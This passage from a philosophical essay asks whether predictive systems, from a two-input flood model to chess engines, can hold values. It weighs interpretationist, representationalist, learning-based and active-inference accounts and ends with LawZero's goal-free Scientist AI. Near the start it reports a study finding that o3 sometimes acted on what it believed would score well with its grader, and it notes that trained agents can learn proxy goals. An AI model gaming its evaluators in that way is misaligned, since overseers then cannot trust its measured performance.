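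This is hard to reconcile with Turner's expectation that reward would not become a main motive. But Turner was writing mostly about agents that start from nothing, and left open what happens with a language model that has already read about rewards and graders. Højmark and colleagues also don't claim that o3 wanted approval for its own sake, since their measure doesn't distinguish that from seeking approval as a means to something else. Their result shows that training for a high score sometimes produces a system that responds to what it believes will score well. People have to test whether it has done so in a given case.

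### What "it values accuracy" would explain

Nobody could run this test on the flood model. Its only inputs are a level and a rise, so there is no way to give it a belief about how the engineer scored it. If the engineer announces that the town will now judge forecasts by log loss, the announcement won't affect the model's next forecast.

Its training doesn't determine what it would value, either. A model that can match the true probabilities ends up with the same formula whether the engineer trained it on squared loss or log loss. If it valued whatever it was trained on, the same formula would value low squared loss in one town and low log loss in the next. One could reply that history matters, as it does to the difference between a banknote and a perfect forgery. But this kind of history gives the formula a purpose in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and a bottle cap has a purpose in that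 sense without valuing anything.

If a predictor did have a goal, that goal might not be accuracy about floods. The engineer computed the losses from the town's record book, so a system that aimed to match the book would have done equally well in training. The two goals would lead to different predictions if the person who keeps the book started missing floods at weekends. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises the same problem for an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. The agent may learn a goal that fits the training cases but leads to different answers on code designed to mislead it.

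If someone built a dam upstream, we would expect a human flood forecaster who valued accuracy to notice the run of bad forecasts, suspect the gauge and find out about the dam. A flood model trained on thirty years of earlier data would keep forecasting as if the dam weren't there for as long as the council ran it. We can fully explain the model's good record before the dam without mentioning values, because training fitted its parameters to those thirty years of data and the river kept behaving the same way.

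The phrase would explain more about a different program that compared its forecasts with the outcomes every month and adjusted its formula when they diverged. After the dam, we could predict that its forecasts would get worse for a while and then recover, without knowing which formula it would end up with. The program would measure its accuracy and act to restore it, much as a thermostat does with temperature.

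## What does it take for a system to have values of its own?

People disagree about whether a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Philosophers have given several accounts of what it takes to want or value something. They mostly had people and animals in mind, but we can apply their accounts to simple machines.

A pattern detector has values if values are defined broadly enough. apxhard, in *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, defines a value system as anything that "collapses a space of possibilities into a single actuality". A game-playing program counts because it makes one of many possible moves. So does whatever makes a person say one sentence rather than another. apxhard prefers this definition to one that treats values as statements about what ought to be, because this definition describes a mechanism.

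The flood model has values by this definition, because it could output any number between 0 and 1 and outputs one of them. But so does the river, because it could be at many levels tomorrow and will be at one. apxhard accepts this kind of result and even calls the laws of physics a value system. The definition makes the fifth step of the argument true, but only in a sense in which things like rivers and puddles also have values.

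### Values that come from a designer

Some philosophers of technology use a narrower definition, under which an artefact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and their design makes it do so when people use it properly. A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers design dikes to keep floods out and dikes generally do. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it for that, so it doesn't embody killing. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, even if its designers wanted to help patients.

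The flood model embodies safety in this sense if the engineer built it to protect the residents and it does protect them. Suppose instead that the siren sounds nearly every week, because both the loss function and the threshold reflect the council's caution, and the residents all learn to sleep through it. The model then doesn't embody safety, even though the engineer intended it to serve safety.

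This account deals awkwardly with unintended harm. A program that recommends videos may steadily push people towards falsehoods, although its designers only wanted to please their customers. On this account, the program doesn't embody a disregard for truth, because nobody designed it to mislead. Defenders answer that designers who learn of such harm have a duty to redesign the program, and that until they do, it fails to embody a good value. That seems a reasonable way to assign blame, but it makes a program's values depend on what its makers had in mind.

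Critics think a program can't contain values, because a value is something people consider important and a program is a set of instructions and numbers. They point to a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral, but a social network showed it to fewer women than men. The network auctioned its advertising space, and other advertisers were bidding more to reach young women, who are valuable customers. No instruction in the code favoured men. The result came from the code together with other companies' bids, so the critics look for values in the whole arrangement of people and machines.

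The outcome of this dispute hardly affects whether a system has values of its own. Even those who think artefacts can embody values say it would be a mistake to describe people as embodying them, because people *have* values and can put them into other things, which machines can't. On their account, the values that a flood model embodies belong to somebody else.

### Wanting as the best explanation of behaviour

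Chess players often predict a computer's next move by asking what a sensible opponent who wanted to win would do. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) compared this with two other methods. In principle, someone could work out the move from the physics of the circuits, which would be hopeless, or from the program, which in the best computers was already too complicated even for its designers. Treating the computer as a rational player was the only practical method. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and was careful not to claim that such computers "really have beliefs and desires".

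Ten years later, Dennett dropped that reservation in *True Believers* (1981). He argued that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. Dennett applied the stance even to clams and thermostats. He described a clam as keeping its shell shut until it believes the danger is over, and a thermostat as turning off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, which was a useful way to think about protecting a water pump.

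If lightning can have desires, a flood model surely can, so interpretationists need a limit on which systems count as having them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, raise this problem for thermometers and report Dennett's solution, which is to attribute beliefs and desires to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Anyone who knows that mercury expands in the heat can predict a thermometer's reading just as well without saying that it wants to tell us the temperature.

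Thermostats are harder to exclude because they act on the temperature. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter test, the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A hungry animal may dig, climb or follow a smell, and no single chemical mechanism explains all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food groups behaviours that would otherwise have little in common. One simple mechanism already explains everything a thermostat does, so there is nothing left to group by saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees Fahrenheit.

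The flood model is a weaker candidate for having values than the thermostat. Anyone with the formula can predict its forecasts exactly. Assuming that it wants to be accurate leads to wrong predictions once somebody builds a dam, because the model keeps using the same formula.

It would also be impossible to tell what the model wanted. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that interpretationists work out beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. When the engineer gave flood days ten times the weight, the model forecast 53% on days when the real chance was 10%. Perhaps it wanted to be accurate and believed the chance was 53%, or it believed the chance was 10% and wanted to frighten the council. We could test a human forecaster's beliefs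 by checking whether they had moved their own car uphill. The flood model only produces forecasts, so none of its behaviour could favour one interpretation over the other.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that Dennett's test can make agency seem to depend on the observer. A beginner may need to think of a chess engine as wanting to win, while somebody with unlimited patience could work through its program instead. Dennett insists that belief is objective, even though people can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance, because whether the stance gives good predictions is a matter of fact. This leaves room for argument about chess engines and about language models, which Goldstein and Levinstein treat as an open case, but very little room for argument about a formula with two inputs.

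### Wanting as a state inside the system

Other philosophers, called representationalists, think that wanting something means having an inner state that represents it and affects behaviour in the right way. On this view, good predictions are only evidence of a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Jerry Fodor's version, which requires these states to have a content that the world can match or fail to match, and to have effects. Everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must also be mostly true of them, for example that people who want something tend to do what they believe will get it.

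A system needs more than representations to have values. A thermometer represents a room's temperature, but it only changes to match the room. A thermostat also has a setting, say 20 degrees Celsius, and it changes the room's temperature to match that setting. The setting therefore functions like a desire, but only to a small extent, because if the boiler breaks down, the thermostat won't shut the windows or light a fire, as a person who wanted a warm room might.

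The flood model has nothing like this setting. Its forecast is like the mercury because it follows the river. The numbers a, b and c affect every forecast, but they don't represent a state of the river or the town that the model works to bring about.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's clearest example of a machine with desires is a character in Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants each run on a language model with a file of memories in plain English. One character's file included a sentence describing it as wanting to hold a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. The sentence had content and helped cause this behaviour, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it meets Fodor's conditions. Sceptics may reply that a sentence about wanting a party is different from wanting one, but the character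 does have an identifiable state that could be the desire.

Some theories require more than this. According to the hedonic theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a machine without feelings can't want anything. Timothy Schroeder, a philosopher who draws on neuroscience, connects desire with learning. In his view, roughly, a creature wants whatever its brain treats as a reward, and rewards drive a particular kind of learning. The flood model's numbers also came from a kind of learning, so it matters which kinds of learning can produce a desire or a goal.

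### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning can turn mere behaviour into action. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. From then on, Dretske says, its pecking is an action. A thermostat doesn't act in this sense, because its maker set up the connection between the temperature and the boiler.

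In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) objects that these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets them. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. The flood model arguably meets them too, since training connected high, rising water to high forecasts. Butlin thinks AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goal.

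Butlin would add that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to do things because of what they lead to later. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. Suppose a program controls the town's sluice and learns by trial and error in a simulation. Its reward is −1 when the meadow floods and −9 when the town does. If the river is high, opening the sluice floods the meadow at once and ends the danger. Leaving it shut does no harm that day, but the town floods the next day whatever the program does.

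A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action towards

R + γQ,

where R is the immediate reward, Q is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at 0, and let each one move all the way to its new value.

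The first time the program leaves the sluice shut, it receives 0, and its estimate for doing so stays at 0. The next day the town floods, and the estimate for that situation falls to −9. The second time it leaves the sluice shut, the estimate for doing so becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1. The estimate for opening the sluice is never below −1, so from then on the program opens it. It has learned to flood the meadow today because the town would otherwise flood tomorrow.

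The flood model can't learn anything like this. In training, the record supplies the right answer for each day, and the next day's river is the same whatever the model forecasts. A spam filter that keeps learning from the messages its users mark as junk can't either, because it gets the right answer for each message and its verdicts aren't steps towards a later result.

Butlin thinks a system's history determines whether it has a goal. The sluice program keeps its goal after the engineer stops training it, because its behaviour still results from the right kind of learning. Suppose the engineer trains a second program to copy the first, by supplying the right action for each situation. The copy opens the sluice on exactly the same days, but on Butlin's view it has no goal. Dennett would have to treat the two programs alike. Butlin's verdict will seem odd to anyone who thinks that having a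 goal should make some difference to what a system does. A similar verdict about functions is less odd, since many philosophers of biology also base functions on history. The flood model has no goal on either view, because it lacks both the behaviour Dennett requires and the history Butlin requires.

Butlin also excludes programs that plan using a programmer-supplied model of their environment, because they don't learn. A chess engine that learned by playing against itself would therefore have a goal, but one whose programmers wrote every rule by hand would not, even if it played better. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that learn from rewards and also use a model to search ahead are capable of more than this minimal agency.

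Even if the sluice program has a goal, that goal may be the council's, since the council chose the −1 and the −9. Many researchers start from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines this claim both for an agent's own desires and for its designer's goals. The same kind of total can represent either, so we can't tell from the mathematics whose goal it is. A system may also end up with preferences that nobody put into its rewards, as the agents that Brown and Young trained in mazes did. Such preferences are the system's own in the weak sense that nobody else chose them, which is also true of a car's tendency to pull to the left.

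### Valuing as more than wanting

People often want things that they don't value. In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson gave the example of a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash the opponent in the face with the racket. The urge is a real desire, and the player may act on it despite seeing nothing good about doing so. For Watson, a person's values are what they judge, in a calm moment, to be part of a good and defensible life.

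In the essay *Valuing*, Samuel Scheffler says that valuing something requires feelings as well as judgements. On his account, people who value something believe it is worthwhile, are open to various emotions about it, regard those emotions as appropriate, and treat facts about it as reasons for action. For example, someone who values a friendship will worry when it is in trouble, think the worry makes sense, and see the friend's illness as a reason to visit.

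Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Chris Heathwood's similar distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw that was off. Someone in this state is much like a thermostat, and turning on radios doesn't seem to do him any good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a machine might be genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. I doubt this is enough, because the man with the radios could reason that he needed to buy batteries, and the radios would still not appeal to him.

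A chess engine gives higher scores to positions that are more likely to win, but it does not evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. Scheffler's conditions may be too strict for minds unlike ours, since a mind without emotions might still judge that some things are worth protecting. Even if we drop the requirement for emotions, the flood model still fails, because it estimates how likely a flood is without judging whether a flood would be bad.

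### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) develops a related idea by distinguishing reckoning, or skilled calculation, from judgement. Someone who judges is committed to getting the world right and cares about the difference between the world and a description of it. If the river gauge sticks at one metre, the flood model keeps calculating from that reading and has no way to treat it as a mistake about the river.

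In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) tries to explain where caring comes from. A living thing has to keep rebuilding its own parts, which takes a constant supply of food or sunlight, and it dies if the process stops. Some things help the process and others threaten it, and Heylighen thinks this is the origin of good and bad. Evolution gave organisms internal signals that steer them away from danger, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before it has eaten enough to be poisoned. A thirsty animal walks to a water hole and a plant sends its roots deeper, whereas a river that dries up in a drought does nothing to refill itself.

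Like the river, the flood model doesn't have to do anything to go on existing, and bad forecasts harm only the people who rely on them. Heylighen makes a similar point about language models, whose goals come from their users' requests.

However, Heylighen defines values simply as "systematic preferences", criteria that lead to consistent choices, and a chess engine seems to have those. The restriction to living things comes from the account of how values evolved, but something that evolved in one way might also arise in another. People also value things unrelated to their own survival, such as the cause a hunger striker is prepared to die for. Heylighen could say that such values grew out of simpler ones that did serve survival. That may well be true, but the important question is whether a machine has the later kind, and we can't settle that by pointing out that it has no metabolism.

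*Desire homuncularism* takes up Dennett's 2017 suggestion that real minds need parts which themselves care about things in simpler ways. In its example, a company goes on seeking profit when an employee is replaced, but a volunteer club's aims come from its members and change when they do. A club is also harder to fool, because each member would have to be fooled about what that member wants, whereas false figures in a spreadsheet might satisfy a company's aim of making a profit. By this standard, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a goal as simple as a thermostat's, even though its model of the game is very complex.

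This view allows that a machine with the right kind of parts could have values of its own. It has difficulty with the most basic systems, whose parts are physical processes that help to keep each other going. A club gets its aims from members who already have aims, but it is much less clear how processes that don't care about anything can form a system that does.

### Five simple machines

The table applies these accounts to five machines. The fitted line could be the flood model or a straight line through points on a graph.

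| Account | Thermometer | Fitted line | Spam filter | Thermostat | Chess engine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting one possibility (apxhard) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Each could give many outputs and gives one. |
| Embodying a designer's value | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | Somebody may have built it to serve health, comfort or fun, and it may succeed. |
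| Desires as the best explanation (Dennett) | no | no | no | barely | yes | Only the engine is much easier to predict from what it "wants" than from its design. |
| Desires as inner representations | no | no | no | barely | arguably | The thermostat has a setting and the engine a test for checkmate. The others represent nothing that they work to bring about. |
| Learned responses (Dretske) | no | arguably | yes | no | if it learned | Learning has to connect an inner state to the output. |
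| Learning from later effects (Butlin) | no | no | no | no | if it learned by playing | Later results have to shape earlier choices. |
| Valuing (Watson, Scheffler) | no | no | no | no | no | None of them judges anything to be worthwhile. |
| Having a stake (Heylighen) | no | no | no | no | no | None of them has to keep itself alive. |

If a value system is anything that selects one possibility, then a fitted line has values, but so does a river. The line can embody its designer's values, but those aren't its own. It might count as a very simple agent under Dretske's conditions, though AlexNet is a good reason to make those conditions stricter. Under the other accounts, it has neither desires nor values.

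None of these accounts makes having values depend on going beyond the data. Suppose a programmer writes a chess engine by hand, from the rules and a formula for scoring positions. It learns nothing from past games and projects no pattern into the future, so underdetermination doesn't arise for it. Yet it passes Dennett's test, because it finds ways to win from thousands of positions. The flood model fails the test, even though it can't make forecasts without assumptions that go beyond its thirty years of records.

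## Are preferences themselves a kind of prediction?

Most of these accounts assume that expecting a flood is different from wanting to avoid it. Some neuroscientists and philosophers disagree. They think the brain contains only predictions, and that desires are the predictions the brain makes come true by acting. If they are right, a machine that predicts may already have most of what it needs to want something.

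The idea that preferences are a kind of prediction belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing. The best-known version, active inference, comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. When a prediction disagrees with the senses, the brain can remove the mismatch by changing the prediction or by changing the world. On this theory, your brain lifts your arm by predicting the feeling of a raised arm. The prediction is false at first, and your reflexes correct the error by lifting the arm. Similarly, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, by Yon, Heyes and Press, quotes three defenders of the theory, including Friston, as saying that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

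### A goal written as a forecast

In this theory, the surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave it. This is the same quantity as the log loss. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the formula by which an agent scores a possible plan:

expected free energy = Σ E[−ln g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

Both sums run over the future moments that the plan covers. At each moment, x is what the agent observes and z is the hidden state of the world behind it. The goal distribution, g, gives a high probability to the observations the agent wants. E averages over the observations the agent predicts it will get if it follows the plan, so the first term is the expected surprise, measured against the goal. I(z; x) is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the observation. The agent picks a plan with a low score. In Levine's example, a creature's g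 gives a very high probability to being at its normal temperature. Feeling chilly then has a high surprise, so the creature reaches for a coat.

Suppose a program controls the town's sluice and receives a camera image of the high street the next morning. Its goal distribution assigns 95% probability to a dry street and 5% to a flooded one. It predicts a 10% chance of a flood if it opens the sluice and a 60% chance if it keeps the sluice shut.

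| | Open | Leave shut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise, measured against the goal | 0.346 | 1.818 |
| Information expected from the picture | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Expected free energy | 0.021 | 1.145 |

For the open sluice, the first figure is 0.9 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.05), or about 0.346. The camera always shows the true state of the street, so the information equals the uncertainty the picture will remove, which is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325. Subtracting the information from the first figure gives a score of 0.021. The program opens the sluice because this is the lower score.

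Without the second term, the program would be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, with ln g(x) as the utility of each observation. The second term adds a kind of curiosity, which can change the decision. If g gave 60% to a dry street and 40% to a flooded one, the scores would be 0.226 for opening the sluice and 0.081 for leaving it shut, so the program would leave it shut, although its goal still favours a dry street.

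This is easier to understand when expected free energy is written as the sum of risk and ambiguity, as in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024). Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the goal distribution, g. Ambiguity is how unsure the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the hidden state. With a perfect camera, ambiguity is zero, so the program minimizes only risk. A 60% chance of a flood is closer to g's 40% than a 10% chance is, so it has the lower risk.

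### The dark room

Without a goal distribution, a program designed only to keep its observations predictable would do best by covering the camera. The picture would be black every morning, so its surprise would be zero, while the view of the street has an average surprise of 0.325 even with the sluice open. Critics of predictive processing raise the same problem when they ask why animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

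Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what a creature's model leads it to expect. An animal that expects light, food and company will find a dark room very surprising and leave. Some cave animals have evolved to expect the dark, and they stay there. In the sluice program, we could move one percentage point of g from the dry street to a black picture. Covering the camera would then score −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, because a black picture is unwelcome and provides no information.

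Thornton, as the theorist, worries that this reply makes the theory true by definition, since the right expectations can account for any behaviour. Clark, the philosopher, thinks the theory may be "a little bit too accommodating". Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. That may be a reasonable defence of a principle about all living things, but it explains little about any one of them. The sluice program leaves its camera uncovered because of the 1%, which the engineer chose because a covered camera is no use to the town.

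### Why act on an expectation instead of revising it?

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the dark-room problem is serious because prediction alone doesn't explain motivation. Suppose an animal predicts that it is well fed, but its stomach is empty. It can remove the error by eating or by concluding that it is hungry, and something has to make it eat. Klein thinks the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or would take an impossible amount of computation. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain part of the difficulty. An agent that represents both how likely and how valuable things are can compare two actions when the choice arises, while an agent with only predictions would need a long list of predictions about what it will do in each set of circumstances.

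Defenders usually answer that an animal holds some predictions so firmly that evidence can't shift them, so it can remove the error only by acting. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) describes the most basic of these as innate predictions that the body will stay in the states typical of its kind. *Beyond Desire? Agency, Choice, and the Predictive Mind* (Clark, 2020) says desires are webs of prior beliefs, and "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire".

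This answer does not easily explain changes of mind. In another paper, which Junker and colleagues summarise, Klein considers someone who predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". They have to hold this prediction firmly enough to act on it, but drop it at once on learning that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need countless other exceptions too. It is much simpler to say that the person still believes the same thing about thirst but no longer wants the water.

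Yon and colleagues add that a brain can give more weight to a prediction only by giving less to the evidence against it. A single state therefore can't register that your hand is by your side and also make you reach for a mug. Yet people can watch their hand as it moves and correct its path. Yon and colleagues also point to people with addictions who feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

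Junker and colleagues think active inference has a better answer, because the version with expected free energy represents preferences separately from beliefs. The standard computer models have one table for what the agent expects to observe in each state of the world, another for how its actions change that state, and a third for the outcomes it prefers. An agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue soon learns to expect blue, and still prefers red. Junker and colleagues conclude that the preferred outcomes are desires in the ordinary philosophical sense, since they guide action and don't change whenever beliefs about the world do. Some defenders of the theory broadly agree. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that it is compatible with the everyday view that people have both beliefs and desires.

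This answers Klein's challenge by restoring the distinction. The sluice program's forecast and its goal are both probabilities of a flooded street, but the program uses them differently. If the street floods ten mornings in a row with the sluice open, the program should raise its 10% forecast and keep the 5% in g unchanged.

Researchers have also tried letting an agent learn its preferences as it learns its beliefs, from what it observes. In 2021 simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues, agents came to prefer whatever they met most often. Where obstacles were more common than the goal, they learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a traveller in an Italian village who orders at random, notices that spaghetti has come up slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it every night. The traveller's preference is a prediction, but it doesn't depend on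 how the food tastes.

The word "expectation" also makes g sound more like a forecast than it is. Levine points out that any bounded utility function over observations can be written as ln g plus a constant. Suppose a flooded street has a utility of −9 and a dry one has a utility of 0. The matching g gives a flood a probability of 1/(1 + e⁹), or about one day in 8,100, which is roughly one flood every 22 years. A program with this g could still correctly predict that the town will flood every winter. Preferences can therefore be written as probabilities without anyone having to believe those probabilities.

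### Two explanations for one siren

Even if beliefs and preferences are different things, it may be impossible to tell them apart from outside. Suppose a visitor to the town hears the siren but knows nothing about the system behind it. The system may put the chance of a flood at 5% and treat a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or it may put the chance at 10% and treat a miss as about 9.5 times as bad. The visitor can't tell which, because whether the siren sounds depends only on the odds of a flood multiplied by how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. That product is about 1.05 in both cases (1/19 × 20 and 1/9 × 9.5).

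Listening for longer won't tell two systems apart if one's odds are always 19/9 times the other's and its cost ratio is smaller by the same factor, because they will sound the siren on exactly the same days. New evidence needn't close the gap between their odds. If both systems update by the rules of probability and interpret the evidence in the same way, they will multiply their odds by the same amount and keep the same ratio between them.

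People's bets depend on their values as well as their beliefs, which is a problem for a long tradition in decision theory that measures beliefs by bets. If someone will pay at most 10p for a ticket that pays £1 when the river floods, they seem to think the chance of a flood is 10%. But they may think it is 5% and value money a little more than twice as much when their house is under water. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a payment depends on the state of the world in which someone receives it.

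Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how general the problem is. Let p(s) be the probability of each state s and u the utility of what an option yields in that state. Take any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero. Then

Σ p(s) × u = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u,

so every option has the same expected utility under q, with the adjusted utilities, as it had under p. In the flood example, moving from 5% to 10% multiplies the cost of a miss by 0.05/0.10 and the cost of a false alarm by 0.95/0.90. The costs change from 20 and 1 to 10 and 1.06, a ratio of about 9.5. Leonard Savage's famous theory of choice, from the 1950s, seems to extract a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. It does so only by assuming that a payoff is worth the same in every state, and those choices can't test this assumption.

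Many decision theorists think that a person's choices can reveal their beliefs about an event only if they can influence it. Baccelli disputes this, but says that the problem of inferring beliefs from choices turns out to be more complex and no less embarrassing. In an earlier paper, Baccelli argued that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices.

Someone who already knows how bad each kind of error is considered can work out the system's beliefs from its behaviour. If the visitor learns that the council treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, they can infer that the system puts the chance of a flood at 10% at the water level where the siren starts to sound. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this inference. If an agent chooses well across a large enough range of altered environments, and we know its utilities,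 we can recover from its choices an approximate model of how those environments work. We need to know the utilities because behaviour alone doesn't reveal both the model and the goal.

The visitor could also look inside the system. The engineer's formula gives the probability and the council's rule contains the cost ratio, so nothing about this system is undetermined. Being able to factor a number in more than one way, as with 12 = 3 × 4 = 2 × 6, doesn't make its factors the same thing.

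Looking inside a program may not help if it was trained directly to sound the siren. An engineer could train it on the full record with a penalty of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, or discard a little over half of the dry days and reduce the penalty for a miss to about 9.5. Both methods favour the same program, which may contain nothing that corresponds to a probability or a cost. There may then be no fact about whether it "believes" the probability is 5% or 10%. For interpretationists, who identify desires by how well they explain behaviour, this is a real gap in what we can say about the program. This is probably the best case for saying that prediction and value can't be separated, but it depends on the program sounding a siren.

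### If the system might also be making mistakes

The visitor has assumed so far that the system does what it considers best. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), because people often fail to do what they want. They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, possibly badly. They then ask whether an observer can infer both from the agent's behaviour.

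Even unlimited observations of the siren can't show what the system wants, because three different explanations predict the same siren warnings on every day and in every town. The system may hate missed floods and choose well. It may love missed floods and false alarms, and reliably choose whatever will give it least of what it loves. Or it may want nothing and follow a rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that favouring simplicity doesn't rule out the silly explanations, as it rules out wiggly curves through points on a line. Any pair of planner and reward function determines the behaviour, so a full description of the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Given that description, a few extra words are enough to specify a silly pair, such as a perfect planner with a reward for behaving in exactly this way, so the silly pairs are about as simple as any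 pair can be. The true account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need additional assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, which they call normative and which observation can't supply.

The result is sometimes a reason for pessimism about teaching machines what people want. It gives less support to the idea that machines already want things, because anything can be described as a perfect planner for some reward. For example, a river with a water level of two metres can be described as planning perfectly for a reward it gets for being at that level.

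### A system that only forecasts

Expected free energy is a score for plans, and the flood model doesn't make plans. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) found that what counts as minimising free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences. An agent without preferences ends up with an accurate picture of the world, while one with preferences also seeks the outcomes it prefers. Training a flood model on log loss resembles the case without preferences, and it includes no table of preferred outcomes.

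Someone could still assign the flood model a goal distribution. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent's lack of preferences about some part of what it observes as "liking whatever we predict will happen", so that g equals the forecast and the risk is zero. By this convention, the flood model likes a 10% chance of a flood on Tuesday and a 90% chance on Wednesday equally well. The convention fills a gap in the formula, but because g matches every forecast, it can't express a preference for a dry street over a flooded one.

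The boldest claim of active inference, that every desire is a prediction, doesn't imply that every prediction is a desire. Clark says only that some predictions become "positioned" to bring about actions. The prediction of a raised arm can lift the arm because it is connected to muscles, while a forecast of a flood has no effect on the water. If an engineer connected a flood-forecasting formula to a sluice, and the sluice moved to whichever position would make the forecast come true, a forecast of a flood would start to work like a desire for one.

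## Can a system predict without wanting anything?

The flood model makes forecasts without wanting anything. But it is a formula with two inputs and contains no information about people or what the town does with its forecasts. It is much less clear that a system could understand the world as well as the best scientists and still have no preference about what happens in it.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a system that predicts without wanting anything, which it calls the Scientist AI. Physics inspired the idea. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whether the person asleep underneath is good or bad. An accurate simulation of gravity would predict where the apple lands without favouring any landing place. LawZero thinks a system could also predict what people, companies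 and other AI systems will do without favouring any outcome.

According to LawZero, agency has three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Weighing scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Even a brilliant system can't affect the world without affordances, and without goals it has no reason to use them one way rather than another. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and leave out the goals.

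The Scientist AI would have a generator that proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and an estimator that gives the probability that each statement is true. It doesn't matter much if the generator sometimes produces a misleading argument, as long as the estimator gives it a low probability. The estimator is therefore the part that must have no preferences.

### Recording who said what

Most of what a system could learn about the world is in human writing, which causes two problems. People write to persuade, entertain or get something done, so a system trained to continue their text learns facts and also how people pursue goals. People also write things that aren't true.

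LawZero's solution is contextualisation, rewriting the training data so that each claim becomes a record of somebody making it. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. If people flooded the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them in the usual way would start to repeat the claim. A system trained on contextualised data would only learn more about the people who write such pages.

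In the system proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a few kinds of statement, such as direct measurements and mathematical proofs, go into the data as plain facts. Everything else would go in as a record that somebody claimed X, and the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim and give it a probability.

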